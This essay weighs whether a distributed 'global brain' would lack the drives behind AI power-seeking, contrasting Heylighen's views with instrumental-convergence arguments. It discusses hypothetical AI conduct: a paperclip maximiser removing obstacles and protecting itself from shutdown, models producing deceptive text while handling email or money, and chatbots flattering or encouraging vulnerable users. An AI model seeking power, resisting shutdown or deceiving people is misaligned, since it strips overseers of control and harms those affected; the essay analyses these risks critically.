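# Would a Distributed Global Brain Lack the Drives Behind AI Power-Seeking?

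## What the global brain is and why it is said to lack a drive for power

The global brain is the problem-solving network formed by all people, their machines and the links between them. Researchers who use the term compare it to a nervous system for humanity and expect it to become far more intelligent than any person. The idea's leading theorist is Francis Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *The Global Brain FAQ* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 2000), he explained that no person, organisation or computer controls the network, because its "thought" processes are spread over all its components.

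In Heylighen's account, the global brain has a body, formed by people and their tools, buildings and cars. Together they make up a superorganism, a system of organisms that functions like an organism. Ore, water and oil go in, industry turns them into goods, and waste comes out. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he also called global society autopoietic, meaning that it keeps producing its own components, as a living cell does. He concluded that it is a living system.

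On his account, the network solves problems. In an interview with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the website of the IEET, a technology think tank, he said the network would give people who need to do something but don't know how a range of more or less adequate approaches. He roughly compares this to a search engine, which returns a ranked list that the user can scroll down as far as they like. With more data and better algorithms, the suggestions would improve until any individual human intelligence "pales in comparison".

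An early proposal illustrates how a network could learn with nobody in charge. Heylighen and Johan Bollen, then his doctoral student, suggested that whenever one user opens two web pages within a short interval, the link between those pages should gain weight. Each page would display only the links above a minimum weight, so neglected links would disappear without an editor deciding which pages belong together. The later model of challenge propagation, which Heylighen summarises in *The Global Brain*, also uses weighted links. In that model, agents pass problems and opportunities to one another along links that strengthen when they prove useful.

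A standalone superintelligence would be a single AI system that far exceeds human ability and acts as one agent. The global brain starts from the knowledge and abilities people already have, and it is not bounded as a single system. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes people and AI systems working side by side in this network and making up for each other's limitations. A chatbot is then one component among billions, and the disagreement with those who fear a standalone superintelligence is about whether superhuman ability will end up in a single AI system or in the network.

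### From Spencer to the Global Brain Institute

The comparison of society with a body goes back at least to Aristotle, as Heylighen recounts in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer built his sociology on it, but he wrote that consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body, while in a society it is spread through the whole. Others imagined ways to collect the world's knowledge. In 1935 the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet imagined a machine that would register everything in the universe as it happened and show any part of it to anyone in an armchair, and H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia under the name "world brain". Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, gave the idea of a global brain a religious form with what he called the noosphere, a layer of thought enclosing the Earth. The British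 physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982.

The idea became a research programme once the web existed. Heylighen and Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, with a mailing list, in 1996, and Heylighen organised a first workshop in Brussels in 2001. The Global Brain Institute followed in 2012 with Heylighen as director, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019). CLEA, the university centre that housed the institute, acknowledges in *global brain and the future information society* that a donation from the foundation of the technology investor Yuri Milner paid for it. In a seminar abstract, *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, Heylighen set out one aim, a computer simulation of the global brain with a mathematical foundation. In 2017 he and Marta Lenartowicz introduced a journal issue on the subject with *The Global Brain as a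 Model of the Future Information Society*.

Goertzel (2015) compared the views of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two best-known theorists of the risk from superintelligence, with those of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute.

### Utility functions and instrumental convergence

The worry about a standalone superintelligence usually starts from a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest number. If the number is how many paperclips exist, a world with a million and one paperclips ranks above a world with a million, however much the two differ in wages, human lives or anything else. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with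 the highest total.

Bostrom turned this into the standard cautionary tale. Engineers build a superintelligent AI and give it the goal of producing as many paperclips as possible. The AI is much cleverer than its makers and finds ways to convert sand, water, air and eventually people into paperclips. Nobody can stop it because nobody can follow what it is doing, and it continues until it has used up the universe.

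Suppose the machine in the tale expects to make a million paperclips next year and sees a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch it off first. Removing that chance is worth 100,000 paperclips to it, so it has a reason to protect itself, even though it doesn't hate people and survival appears nowhere in its utility function. Goals that an agent pursues as means to something else are called instrumental goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share many of the same instrumental goals. A machine that collected stamps, for example, would have the same reason to protect itself.

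The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed such aims in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), as did Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Heylighen sums up the aims in this literature as power, resource accumulation, self-preservation, intelligence and the elimination of obstacles. Humans are obstacles because they hold resources and can interfere, so a sufficiently capable agent with almost any goal would have both the motive and the means to push them aside.

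### The argument that the network has no such drives

Against this background the case for the global brain looks simple:

1. Superhuman intelligence will arise in a network of people and machines, and not in a single AI system.
2. Such a network has no central utility function.
3. The feared drives for survival, resources and power come from having a central utility function.
4. So the network will lack those drives.

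No single work seems to contain the whole argument. It is a reconstruction from texts Heylighen wrote over more than 25 years, several of them on other subjects, and they support some steps much more directly than others.

He states premise 1 outright in the abstract of *Return to Eden?* (2013), reproduced on the P2P Foundation Wiki, where he argues that the coming superhuman intelligence will be distributed across all people and artefacts. *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a reason. He holds that intelligence depends on rich and constant contact with the world through sensing and acting. A closed system therefore could not become superhuman by improving itself, because it could rewrite its own code indefinitely without learning anything new about the world outside.

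This counts against a sealed program, but much less against a single AI system with its own sensors, robots and internet connection. Heylighen answers that no independent AI could match the combined efforts of people, instruments and machines. He grants that AI has had impressive results with mathematical conjectures, but cites two case studies by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents did significantly worse than humans on open-ended questions. Two case studies from one year are weak evidence for a forecast about where superhuman intelligence will arise. The forecast matters because the network's harmlessness would be little reassurance if a standalone superintelligence appeared anyway.

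For premise 2 the nearest text is the FAQ of 2000. Asked whether the global brain could escape human control, Heylighen replied there that it is "not an autonomous system" that could suddenly stop obeying commands. It emerges from what everybody does, and if people stopped using the network it would cease to exist. That is a claim about controllers, however, and premise 2 is about utility functions. An agent's utility function is a description of how its choices hang together, and it need not be stored in any one place. Heylighen's own favourite comparison brings out the difficulty. In a passage that organism.earth quotes, he calls it a fallacy to imagine the mind as a human-like agent inside the brain that monitors and controls the body. Brains, then, have no central controller either, and plenty of people with brains want power. (Whether power-seeking requires a single utility function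 at all is partly a mathematical question, and formal results bear on it.)

Not all global brain researchers expect the network to stay without a centre. In his book *Creating Internet Intelligence*, Goertzel envisions powerful AI systems purposefully guiding the world's computer networks. In the interview on the IEET site, Heylighen told him that conscious attention is a bottleneck in humans, because a hard problem needs the whole brain and so people reflect on one at a time. He saw no particular reason for the global brain to develop such a bottleneck, since billions of people and their computers can work on many hard problems in parallel. Goertzel wondered about problems so much harder than anything a human could attempt that they would occupy the whole network. Heylighen agreed that this deserved more investigation. If such a bottleneck did form, the network would need some way to choose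 which problem to work on next, and that would look much like a central goal.

Premise 3 has the weakest textual support of the three. Heylighen objects that stories of instrumental convergence portray an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer", whose one overriding goal determines all the others. But he applies this objection to living organisms and large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, not to the global brain. The objection also proves less than the argument requires. Even if a single utility function produces a drive for power, a system without one might get that drive from another source. Premise 3 therefore has to mean that the drives come *only* from a central utility function, and Heylighen himself believes otherwise. He writes that humans have no single utility function, yet they compete for wealth, power and status, which he attributes to natural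 selection. To reach the conclusion, he would also have to show that nothing comparable to natural selection has shaped the global brain.

Omohundro has some sympathy with the conclusion. In an interview with Goertzel (2011), in *The Global Brain, Existential Risks, and the Future of AGI*, he said he was much more drawn to an "ecosystem" of many different AI systems than to a single dominant one. A single ruling system felt fragile to him, because mistakes in its design might quickly become irreversible. This reason doesn't depend on whether the system has a utility function. He suggested capping the matter and energy that each member of the ecosystem may use, but noted that small agents could form coalitions and overthrow the whole structure. The global brain has the same problem. Its members include companies, states and AI agents with aims of their own, and an argument about the network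 as a whole doesn't settle what those members might do together.

### An aim for the whole

Heylighen expects more from the network than an absence of bad drives. In the abstract of *Return to Eden?* he predicts that within a few decades the global brain will have practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything needed to solve our problems, be available anywhere at any time, and provide any product or service at negligible cost. The fourth is omnibenevolence, which he describes as "aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number". He foresees dangers, including cascading failures, but treats them as disturbances on the way to a utopia. He repeats the four attributes on the institute's website and offers his scenario as a counterweight to gloomy predictions, including those about superintelligent robots.

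The fourth attribute already gives the global brain as a whole an aim, "the greatest happiness for the greatest number." This is an odd choice, because the phrase is the slogan of utilitarianism, the moral theory that ranks outcomes by how much happiness they contain. A rule that ranks every outcome by total happiness is a utility function. Read literally, the abstract supports premise 1 and contradicts premise 2.

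"Aiming" can also be read more loosely, as shorthand for a result that many separate choices produce. The FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web supports this reading. There Heylighen writes that the goals guiding the global brain will be those of humanity, and he compares it to a market, whose overall goal is to satisfy demand. Buyers and sellers look after themselves, and supply follows demand without anyone intending to satisfy demand as a whole. The network would likewise serve many private wishes at once, bringing early jazz to one listener and baroque music to another.

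The shorthand still describes something. Elsewhere in the same FAQ, Heylighen expects the global brain to react strongly to events that help or hinder its goals, mobilising people, machines or resources to deal with them. This is close to having an as-if goal, an end that a system reliably moves towards, and returns to when disturbed, even if no part of it represents or intends that end. Energy, computing power and uninterrupted operation would be as useful for spreading happiness as for making paperclips. Anyone who believes that the network will be benevolent and have no drives therefore has to explain why a benevolent aim, unlike every other kind, would not lead to instrumental goals.

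## How challenge propagation solves problems without a central goal

The most promising explanation is that the network's members pursue their own aims, such as a dry cellar or a date for Saturday, and pass on whatever they can't finish to people who can do more with it. If this works often enough, the network solves problems that no member could solve alone, even though nobody is pursuing a goal for the network as a whole.

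In a 2012 working paper, Heylighen describes problem solving by keeping the agents fixed and following the problem, which he calls a challenge, as it travels from one agent to the next. Other accounts usually start with an agent who has a goal and searches for a way to reach it, as a chess player searches through possible moves. *Mind outside Brain* (Heylighen and Beigi, 2018) defines a challenge as a situation, such as meeting a poisonous snake or finding a tasty treat, that prompts an agent to act because acting would leave it better off than doing nothing.

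Most large challenges take more than one agent to resolve. An architect can draw up the plan for a house but can't build it alone. The finished plan becomes a challenge for a contractor, whose work creates further challenges for carpenters and plumbers. Each partial result gives someone else a reason to act until somebody has solved the problem or used up the opportunity, at which point Heylighen calls the challenge fully "relaxed."

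Heylighen and Beigi also describe a client's request to an office. John takes the call and recognises the general type of request, but knows nothing about that type. He passes it to Ann, who recognises the important part and knows that Barbara is the expert on it. Barbara sees that it belongs to Tom's department, Tom recommends a response, and a fifth colleague, Jane, carries it out. Together they knew how to answer the request, though none of them did alone. If Barbara were working in a different room and Ann couldn't reach her, the client would get no answer even though everyone still knew as much as before, so part of the office's knowledge was in the links between its people.

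This is a good argument that knowledge can be spread over a network, but a weaker one that a network needs no central goal, because John and Ann work for an organisation that somebody founded, funded and divided into departments. The open-source example has the same weakness, since volunteers all over the world write code for the Linux operating system but a small group of maintainers controls what goes into it.

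*Towards an Intelligent Network for Matching Offer and Demand* gives a cleaner example, looking for a date. You ask your friend Carl, who knows nobody suitable and asks Lisa, who asks her own friends until one of them suggests somebody. The search can also start from the other end. Lisa's friend Beth, who has never heard of you, introduces Lisa to a friend who is single. Lisa then introduces him to Carl, who introduces him to you. Both searches can succeed without anyone directing them, but Heylighen admits that challenges passed between acquaintances travel slowly and often miss the person best placed to help. He expects the internet to fix much of this, because software can send a request straight to the people most likely to answer it.

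### The mathematical model

Heylighen and four colleagues at the institute wrote the idea down as a mathematical model in 2012. In his seminar summary of it, Heylighen describes people as agents that try to maximise their own benefit. So the model has plenty of goals, but they all belong to individual agents. Each agent has a need vector, which is a list of numbers describing the situation it would like to be in. It also meets situations, which are lists of the same kind. A challenge is the difference between the two:

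C = S − N

Here S is the situation and N is what the agent needs, so in this model a challenge is always relative to a particular agent. If a flat is at 17 degrees with 60 decibels of traffic noise, a tenant who would like 21 degrees and 40 decibels faces the challenge (−4, +20). Another tenant, who likes a cool flat and doesn't mind traffic, may need exactly 17 degrees and 60 decibels. For this tenant the difference is (0, 0), and there is no challenge.

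A simulation then repeats a short cycle:

1. A generator hands a new challenge to an agent, since a simulated network has no outside world to supply one.
2. The agent relaxes the challenge as far as its abilities allow. The first tenant turns up the heating, so that (−4, +20) becomes (0, +20).
3. The agent collects a benefit for the part it has relaxed.
4. The agent passes the rest on. The stronger a link is, the more likely the challenge is to travel along it.
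5. Links that carried something useful gain strength, and useless ones lose it.

Step 2 makes it worthwhile to pass a challenge on. Each agent has limited abilities and particular needs, so it leaves some of the possible benefit for the next agent. The network improves in step 5. Heylighen writes in the summary of his talk *Towards a Global Brain* (2014) that a link gains weight whenever agents extract benefit from the challenges that reach them along it. An agent only has to notice whether it is better off for this to work, so it doesn't need a map of the network.

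The model's measure of distributed intelligence is the total benefit that all n agents extract:

B = B₁ + B₂ + … + Bₙ

This is more precise than an older definition of Heylighen's. In a 1999 abstract in *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, he called a group collectively intelligent if it could solve more problems than its individual members. Adding up benefits can account for partial solutions and for the difference in importance between a lost key and an epidemic, which a count of solved problems leaves out.

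### An example with four agents

This example uses invented numbers and roughly the simplest rules that fit the description above. Ana grows apples, Ben bakes, Chloe makes cider and Dan sells flowers. Each kilo of apples an agent uses counts as one unit of benefit. Ana can use 20 kilos per harvest, Ben 30, Chloe 45 and Dan none. Ana can send her leftover apples to either Ben or Dan, and Ben can send his to Chloe.

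All three links start with a strength of 0.5. When Ana chooses between Ben and Dan, the odds follow the strengths of her two links, so at first each is equally likely. After every delivery, the link that carried it changes as follows:

new strength = old strength + 0.2 × (g − old strength)

The value of g is 1 if the receiver benefited and 0 if not. The learning rate, 0.2, sets how much a single experience changes the link.

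Ana's first harvest is 100 kilos. She uses 20 and happens to send the other 80 to Dan, who has no use for them and lets them rot. Her second harvest is the same size, and this time she sends the 80 kilos to Ben. He uses 30 and passes 50 to Chloe, who uses 45.

| | First harvest | Second harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Ana to Dan | Ana to Ben to Chloe |
| Total benefit | 20 | 20 + 30 + 45 = 95 |
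| Link from Ana to Dan | falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | stays at 0.4 |
| Link from Ana to Ben | stays at 0.5 | rises from 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Link from Ben to Chloe | stays at 0.5 | rises from 0.5 to 0.6 |

At the third harvest Ana will choose Ben with a probability of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 60 per cent. The expected total benefit has therefore risen from 57.5 at the start to 65. If everybody's needs stay the same, Dan's link will fade and the total will settle at 95. None of the four wants to prevent waste, and Ana doesn't have to know that Chloe exists.

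This process can go wrong when a go-between gains nothing from passing a challenge on. Suppose Ben has stopped baking with apples but still knows Chloe. He passes all 80 kilos to her and she uses 45, which is much better than letting them rot. But because Ben has gained nothing, Ana's link to him, her only route to Chloe, falls from 0.5 to 0.4, just as her link to Dan did. Ann in the office is in Ben's position, since all she contributes is knowing whom to call. One remedy is for whoever finishes the job to pass part of the reward back along the chain. Chloe could send Ben some cider, for example. In the office, wages do this, but the person who sets them has an aim for the whole firm.

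The learning rule also depends on agents knowing what is good for them. On the blog that carried the summary of Heylighen's 2014 talk, a commenter asked about spam and false information, which many people pass on, and whether there might be "collective stupidity" too. The reply was that a link gains strength only if the receiver benefits. Nobody benefits from spam, so people come to trust its senders less. That is convincing for spam, but less so for false information. A simulation calculates each agent's benefit from needs that are specified exactly, but a real reader who enjoys a false rumour feels better off and keeps listening to whoever sent it.

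### What the simulations tested

*Simulating the Global Brain with MATLAB* (Busseniers, 2013) described a computer version of the model. It had several "styles" of processing challenges, sending them and updating the links, and adjustable settings such as the learning rate and the percentage of challenges that agents send on. Busseniers first varied one setting at a time to check the group's hypotheses, then tried further combinations, and looked at which kinds of agents ended up connected. The main criterion was how much distributed intelligence increased, but the seminar announcement gives no figure for this. Nor does the announcement of *ChallProp* (Veitas, 2013), a later talk on the open-source software that the institute was developing to run such simulations.

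Even a large increase in benefit would need careful interpretation. One commenter on the 2014 talk thought the simulation had supported "a relatively unproblematic assumption", that coordination brings more benefit. This seems right, because the rules strengthen whichever links bring benefit, so a rise is roughly what we should expect, as in the apple example. It would be more informative to compare the network with a central dispatcher who can see everybody's needs, or to add agents who profit from misleading their neighbours.

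The model also had not been tested against the real world. Another commenter suggested Wikipedia, and someone at the institute, evidently Heylighen, agreed that it was a nearly ideal example with freely available data. But he said the institute had not found an elegant way to use those data to confirm or disconfirm the model. So in 2014, challenge propagation was a precise account of how a leaderless network could get better at solving problems, but there was very little evidence that any actual network did so this way.

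### Comparisons with brains and markets

There is far better evidence that brains and markets solve problems without a central controller, and Heylighen compares the global brain with both.

The comparison with the brain rests on spreading activation. When someone thinks of a lemon, related ideas such as "yellow" and "sour" also become active, and each activates others, most of all along the strongest associations. In P2P Foundation's *Global Brain*, Heylighen likens the links between web pages to these associations. He and Bollen had developed this comparison in 1996, modeling the web as an associative memory and the software agents that explore it by spreading activation as thoughts.

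Challenge propagation differs from this by strengthening links that benefit people. Under the usual rule for the brain, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, a connection between two neurons grows when they are active together. In Heylighen and Bollen's early scheme for the web, the link between two pages similarly gained weight when users opened them in quick succession. Such rules strengthen links according to use, so a popular falsehood can gain as much weight as a popular truth. Strengthening links according to benefit is an improvement as long as people can tell when they have benefited.

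People also differ from neurons in that they have wills of their own and can leave the network when they like. One commenter in 2014 asked whether this ruins the comparison. The reply, again apparently Heylighen's, was that self-organising networks keep working even when a sizable part of them stops responding as usual. He pointed to stigmergy, the coordination of work through traces left in a shared medium. Heylighen's *Stigmergy* explains that a trace is both a memory of what has been done and a signal of what still needs doing. A half-written Wikipedia article is such a trace. If its author loses interest, the next reader can still see the gap and may fill it. This helps the case for a network without drives, because the work continues without anybody trying to keep the network going.

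Markets are the better comparison for a network of people with conflicting wishes. In his classic 1945 account, Friedrich Hayek described the price system as a mechanism for communicating information. In a passage quoted in *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge*, he stressed how little each participant needs to know. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises and thousands of manufacturers use less copper, even if they have never heard of the mine.

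Heylighen's *The Economy as a Distributed, Learning Control System* analyses the same process as a feedback loop, like the one a thermostat uses to hold a room at a set temperature. Demand is the goal, and supply is what the loop measures. When supply falls short, the price rises, producers put in more effort, and the gap closes. An economy contains one such loop for each product, and the loops are connected. Heylighen therefore finds many goals in a market, but none for the market as a whole.

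Prices and link strengths both condense a lot of experience into one number that people can use to decide where to direct their efforts. But a price is the same for every buyer, while a link strength concerns only two agents, so Ana's link to Ben can be strong even if Ben is useless to everybody else. Link strengths can therefore match people more finely than money does. Heylighen thinks that money matches them badly. Poor people often have the greatest need for medical care or housing, but markets don't serve them because they can't pay. Rich people can invest their surplus and become richer.

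Heylighen's criticism of money weakens the case for using the market to show that a leaderless network will be harmless. He calls money in practice the most powerful resource to possess, because people can exchange it for almost anything, and he notes that many people now pursue it for its own sake. Resource accumulation is one of the instrumental goals that theorists expect of a standalone superintelligence, and it is widespread in the market, the best example we have of problem solving without a central goal. The people in the market are accumulating the money, rather than the market itself, but this can still harm others, including people who lose their homes as a result.

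His remedy is an offer network, an idea he takes from Goertzel. Suppose Ana wants a haircut and offers apples, the hairdresser wants bread, and the baker wants apples. No two of them can make a deal, but software that searches for longer chains can find a three-way trade that satisfies them all without money. Heylighen would add gifts, so that people with nothing to offer could get started, and a reputation system to discourage those who only take. *The offer network protocol* (2016), from the Global Brain Institute, proposes such a system to match the offers and needs of people, machines and nature across the world.

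Such a network would have no central goal, but it would need common rules. Somebody has to decide what earns a good reputation, and whether caring for a parent counts as much as repairing a car. Heylighen wants a single universal protocol to absorb or replace today's competing platforms. Whoever wrote that protocol would greatly influence what billions of people do for one another, even without giving the network a goal.

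### What success means for the network

In the model, an individual agent such as Ana is better off when a situation comes closer to meeting her needs. It is much less clear what success could mean for the collective, because a challenge has to be a challenge for somebody, and it is hard to see who that is when the challenge belongs to the whole network. If success for the collective only means being useful to its members, then "collective intelligence" may be just a name for many people getting what they want.

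An unsigned reply on the 2014 blog, probably by Heylighen, who answered other comments on the same page, accepts this and makes it the definition of success. According to the reply, distributed intelligence succeeds if all agents satisfy their personal needs, so the collective need is to satisfy individual needs as far as possible. This is a good answer for his side of the argument, because if the network's success is only the success of its members, it has no separate interest that could conflict with theirs.

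Satisfying all agents and maximising total benefit are different standards. If one network gives ten people 10 units of benefit each, and another gives one person 110 units and the other nine nothing, the total-benefit measure rates the second network as more intelligent.

Adding up benefits also requires a common unit. To give the tenant in the cold, noisy flat a single score, a modeller has to decide how many decibels of quiet are worth one degree of warmth, and to add the tenant's score to Ana's, how both compare with a kilo of apples. Heylighen himself denies that this is possible in general. In his paper on offer networks he argues that people can't always rank one thing above another, so value doesn't reduce to a single dimension. This is his objection to money, and it applies equally to the total in his own model. (Whether such a total amounts to a utility function for the network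 is a further question.)

Members' wishes also conflict. Heylighen mentions a patch of forest that some people want to farm and others want to protect for its wildlife. He hopes that an intelligent society will find a solution that suits both sides, or at least a good compromise. In the model as described, no agent is assigned to look for one. Farmers and conservationists each pass challenges among themselves, and the group with the better connections gets the forest.

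Some problems may never begin to propagate. Suppose a filter on a factory chimney would cost the owner 5 units and bring each of 1,000 people, including the owner, a benefit of 0.01. The total benefit would be 10 units, twice the cost, but the owner would lose 4.99 by installing it. Nobody else would pay 5 units for a gain of 0.01 either. The filter is therefore not a challenge for anyone under Heylighen and Beigi's definition, so no one would pass it on. People solve such problems by agreeing on a tax or a law, which means setting an aim for the group. Heylighen expects the global brain to deal with global problems as well as personal ones, and the 2016 paper lists pollution among the problems to tackle. To do so, the network would need more than agents who each pursue their own benefit.

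Heylighen and Beigi also give a different account of what a collective wants. They define an organisation's collective desire by the "attractor" towards which its course of action moves. An attractor is a state in which a system ends up from many different starting points, as a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl wherever it is released. Human members contribute to the attractor, but so do telephones, rulebooks and the position of the coffee room. Nothing guarantees that the members would choose the resulting state. Heylighen describes a money economy in which wealth collects in an ever smaller group. This fits the definition of an attractor quite well, but most people in that economy don't want it.

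## The argument that drives come from evolution, not from intelligence

A system with a drive for resources looks for them and tries again when something gets in its way. This is different from wealth collecting in a few hands, which can happen without anyone aiming at it. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen argues that such drives come from natural selection among living things, and that AI systems have a different history.

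The popular version of this argument is older than Heylighen's. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate others. Heylighen adds an account of how that instinct arose and what machines lack.

### How living things came to have values

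Heylighen contrasts organisms with things that have no goals. A ball rolls wherever somebody pushes it and doesn't come back, and a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. But a thirsty animal will walk a long way to find water, and a plant will send its roots deeper. Heylighen's explanation is that an organism has to keep producing itself. It takes in food and oxygen, turns them into its own parts and gets rid of the waste, and if this process stops, it dies. Natural selection removed the organisms that were bad at keeping the process going, so the survivors' descendants behave as though staying alive matters to them.

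Even a single cell has to distinguish what helps it from what harms it. Its membrane lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out, which Heylighen counts as a primitive system of values. A bacterium changes direction whenever food gets scarcer or poison gets stronger, until it is moving toward the food or away from the poison.

An animal that spits out anything bitter avoids most poisonous berries before they can kill it. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they select among possible actions in place of natural selection. Selectors that evolved later tend to let an animal anticipate danger further ahead. Pain makes a walker pull back from a thorn bush, while sight and imagination let her go around it. In humans, beliefs, plans and social norms also act as vicarious selectors.

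Selectors make mistakes. For example, some sweet fruit is poisonous. But animals that keep making the same mistake die out, and over time evolution has added many other selectors that correct the crude early ones. Nothing in the body adds up all their signals into one number. Very hungry people eat without restraint, and when they are less hungry they remember that they wanted to lose weight. If an animal hears a twig crack while approaching food, fear may suddenly outweigh hunger.

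Heylighen thinks this inconsistency is an advantage. When one selector favours an extreme course of action, others usually restrain it, and the organism can adapt when circumstances change. A machine with the single goal of making paperclips would have no such checks. Heylighen sees early signs of such checks in today's chatbots, which have learned from people with very different values. When asked about climate change, a chatbot typically lists several strategies rather than one optimal solution.

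This explains well why animals are rarely fanatics, but humans have the full set of selectors and still compete for power, as Heylighen's own examples of emperors and kings show. Many values can also serve one end. In his account, taste, pain and fear are all stand-ins for fitness. They may conflict from minute to minute but still steer an animal towards survival and reproduction over its lifetime. So having many values isn't enough to make AI systems harmless, and the argument depends on the claim that they never acquired the drive that the selectors serve.

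### Machines that produce things for others

Heylighen calls AI "allopoietic", meaning that it produces something other than itself, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its goals also come from outside, since a user decides what is worth doing and the AI can only set itself subgoals towards that. If the electricity failed, the program would stop and do nothing to restore it. Data centre staff look after power and cooling, which play no part in the program's decisions.

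He also thinks that developers and customers select AI for the opposite of dominance. Animals that compete for scarce food form pecking orders, because those at the top eat first. AI systems succeed by being useful, which in practice often means being submissive. He worries instead about chatbots flattering people, and about some users with paranoid or suicidal thoughts who have become worse because a chatbot encouraged them.

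He cites Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* for the claim that nothing in this process would induce a desire for power. The two philosophers compare AI development to animal domestication. Natural selection often produces selfish creatures, but a breeder who decides which animals reproduce can produce docile ones, and AI companies are in the breeder's position. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human supervision could become very dangerous.

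Heylighen makes the same exception. He warns that if AI agents needed electricity to grow and copy themselves, they might start to compete with people for it, so he would not give them the ability to replicate. He refers to a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. According to HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, the three want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under complete and centralised human control.

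They also doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison. They argue that people usually breed animals and plants for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't make them harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait that allows humans to control other species. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply to their paper, Boudry quotes this objection and answers that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. That is true, but a chess computer can only move pieces on a board, and no move affects whether anyone switches it off. We can therefore learn little from the example about a system that can operate the servers it runs on.

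The argument from domestication also has a gap, because Boudry and Friederich expressly leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. They reply to people who expect AI to evolve a drive for power, not to those who expect a machine without that drive to seek power as a means to something else. Heylighen therefore needs separate arguments against instrumental goals, and he offers two.

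Heylighen argues that language models have absorbed human values along with human knowledge. A model continues a text with words that are plausible in context, and most of the writers it learned from disapproved of murder and theft. If a user asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it may propose new alloys and faster machines, but Heylighen puts the chance that it will suggest using human flesh at zero. He therefore rejects the orthogonality thesis, at least for language models. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

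He is probably right about human flesh. But seeking power is far more normal in human writing than turning people into paperclips. People write business plans for building up reserves, memoirs about how politicians held on to office, and novels full of characters who hide their mistakes. Boudry, who sides with Heylighen, observes that models trained on the work of people with "all our foibles and inner demons" will produce deceptive text wherever deception makes sense. Boudry takes this to mean that the model is only continuing a story. But if the model can also send emails and move money, the people it deceives may lose just as much even if it is only continuing a story.

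### Could an agent compute the best route to its goal?

The other argument is broader because it concerns every possible AI. It relies on the frame problem, which Heylighen describes as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might be relevant in a realistic world.

His example is chess. A player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns. Somebody who wanted to examine every possible game would therefore have to look at

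30 × 30 × … × 30 = 30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A chatbot that writes 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible answers. Outside games and texts there isn't even a fixed list of moves.

A paperclip maximiser that decided to eliminate all obstacles would have to consider every human being, as well as hurricanes, termites, software bugs, sunspots and burrowing rodents. The remedies would also interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal keeps out termites, but metal can rust, and replacing the metal with concrete creates a risk of concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that no agent could achieve this goal, however intelligent it was. Even a computer made of all the matter in the universe could not finish the search. An intelligent agent needs values to determine what it can ignore, and he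 thinks an agent obsessed with one goal would have discarded those values.

The arithmetic is correct, but chess is a poor example for him because computers play it better than any human without examining 30⁶⁰ sequences. A chess program looks a limited number of moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, there are 30⁶, or 729 million, lines of play. The program can skip most of these because once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the other replies. In the best case this method, called alpha-beta pruning, leaves about 54,000 lines and still finds the same move as a full search. The program can't prove that its move is the best possible, but it only has to play better than its opponent.

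Heylighen grants that rules of thumb can shrink a search and that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, coding and theorem proving. But he argues that these are well-structured problems, unlike predicting societies, markets or the weather. In those areas, he expects extra reasoning to bring diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. For example, no system could predict exactly which person will commit which crime at which moment.

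This limits what an AI could achieve, but it limits the AI's opponents too. None of the emperors and kings in his own examples knew every obstacle they faced. They dealt with the rivals they could see and sometimes died of something they hadn't thought of, but a few still ruled large parts of the world. The impossibility of eliminating every obstacle protects nobody in particular, because an agent can start with the most pressing ones.

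Uncertainty may even make instrumental goals more attractive. Households keep some money because they can't predict all their expenses, and money is useful for almost anything. Similarly, an agent that can't compute the best route to its goal has a reason to collect resources that would help on many routes.

Chess has a small and harmless example of this. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game from its rules and the results of games it played against itself. The rules award no points for keeping a queen, but AlphaZero learned to keep its queen in most positions, because a queen helps with nearly every plan for winning, and to sacrifice it when that led to a win. It had many rules of thumb, as Heylighen would expect of any capable system, but training had shaped them all to serve the goal of winning rather than restrain it.

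### Intelligence before goals

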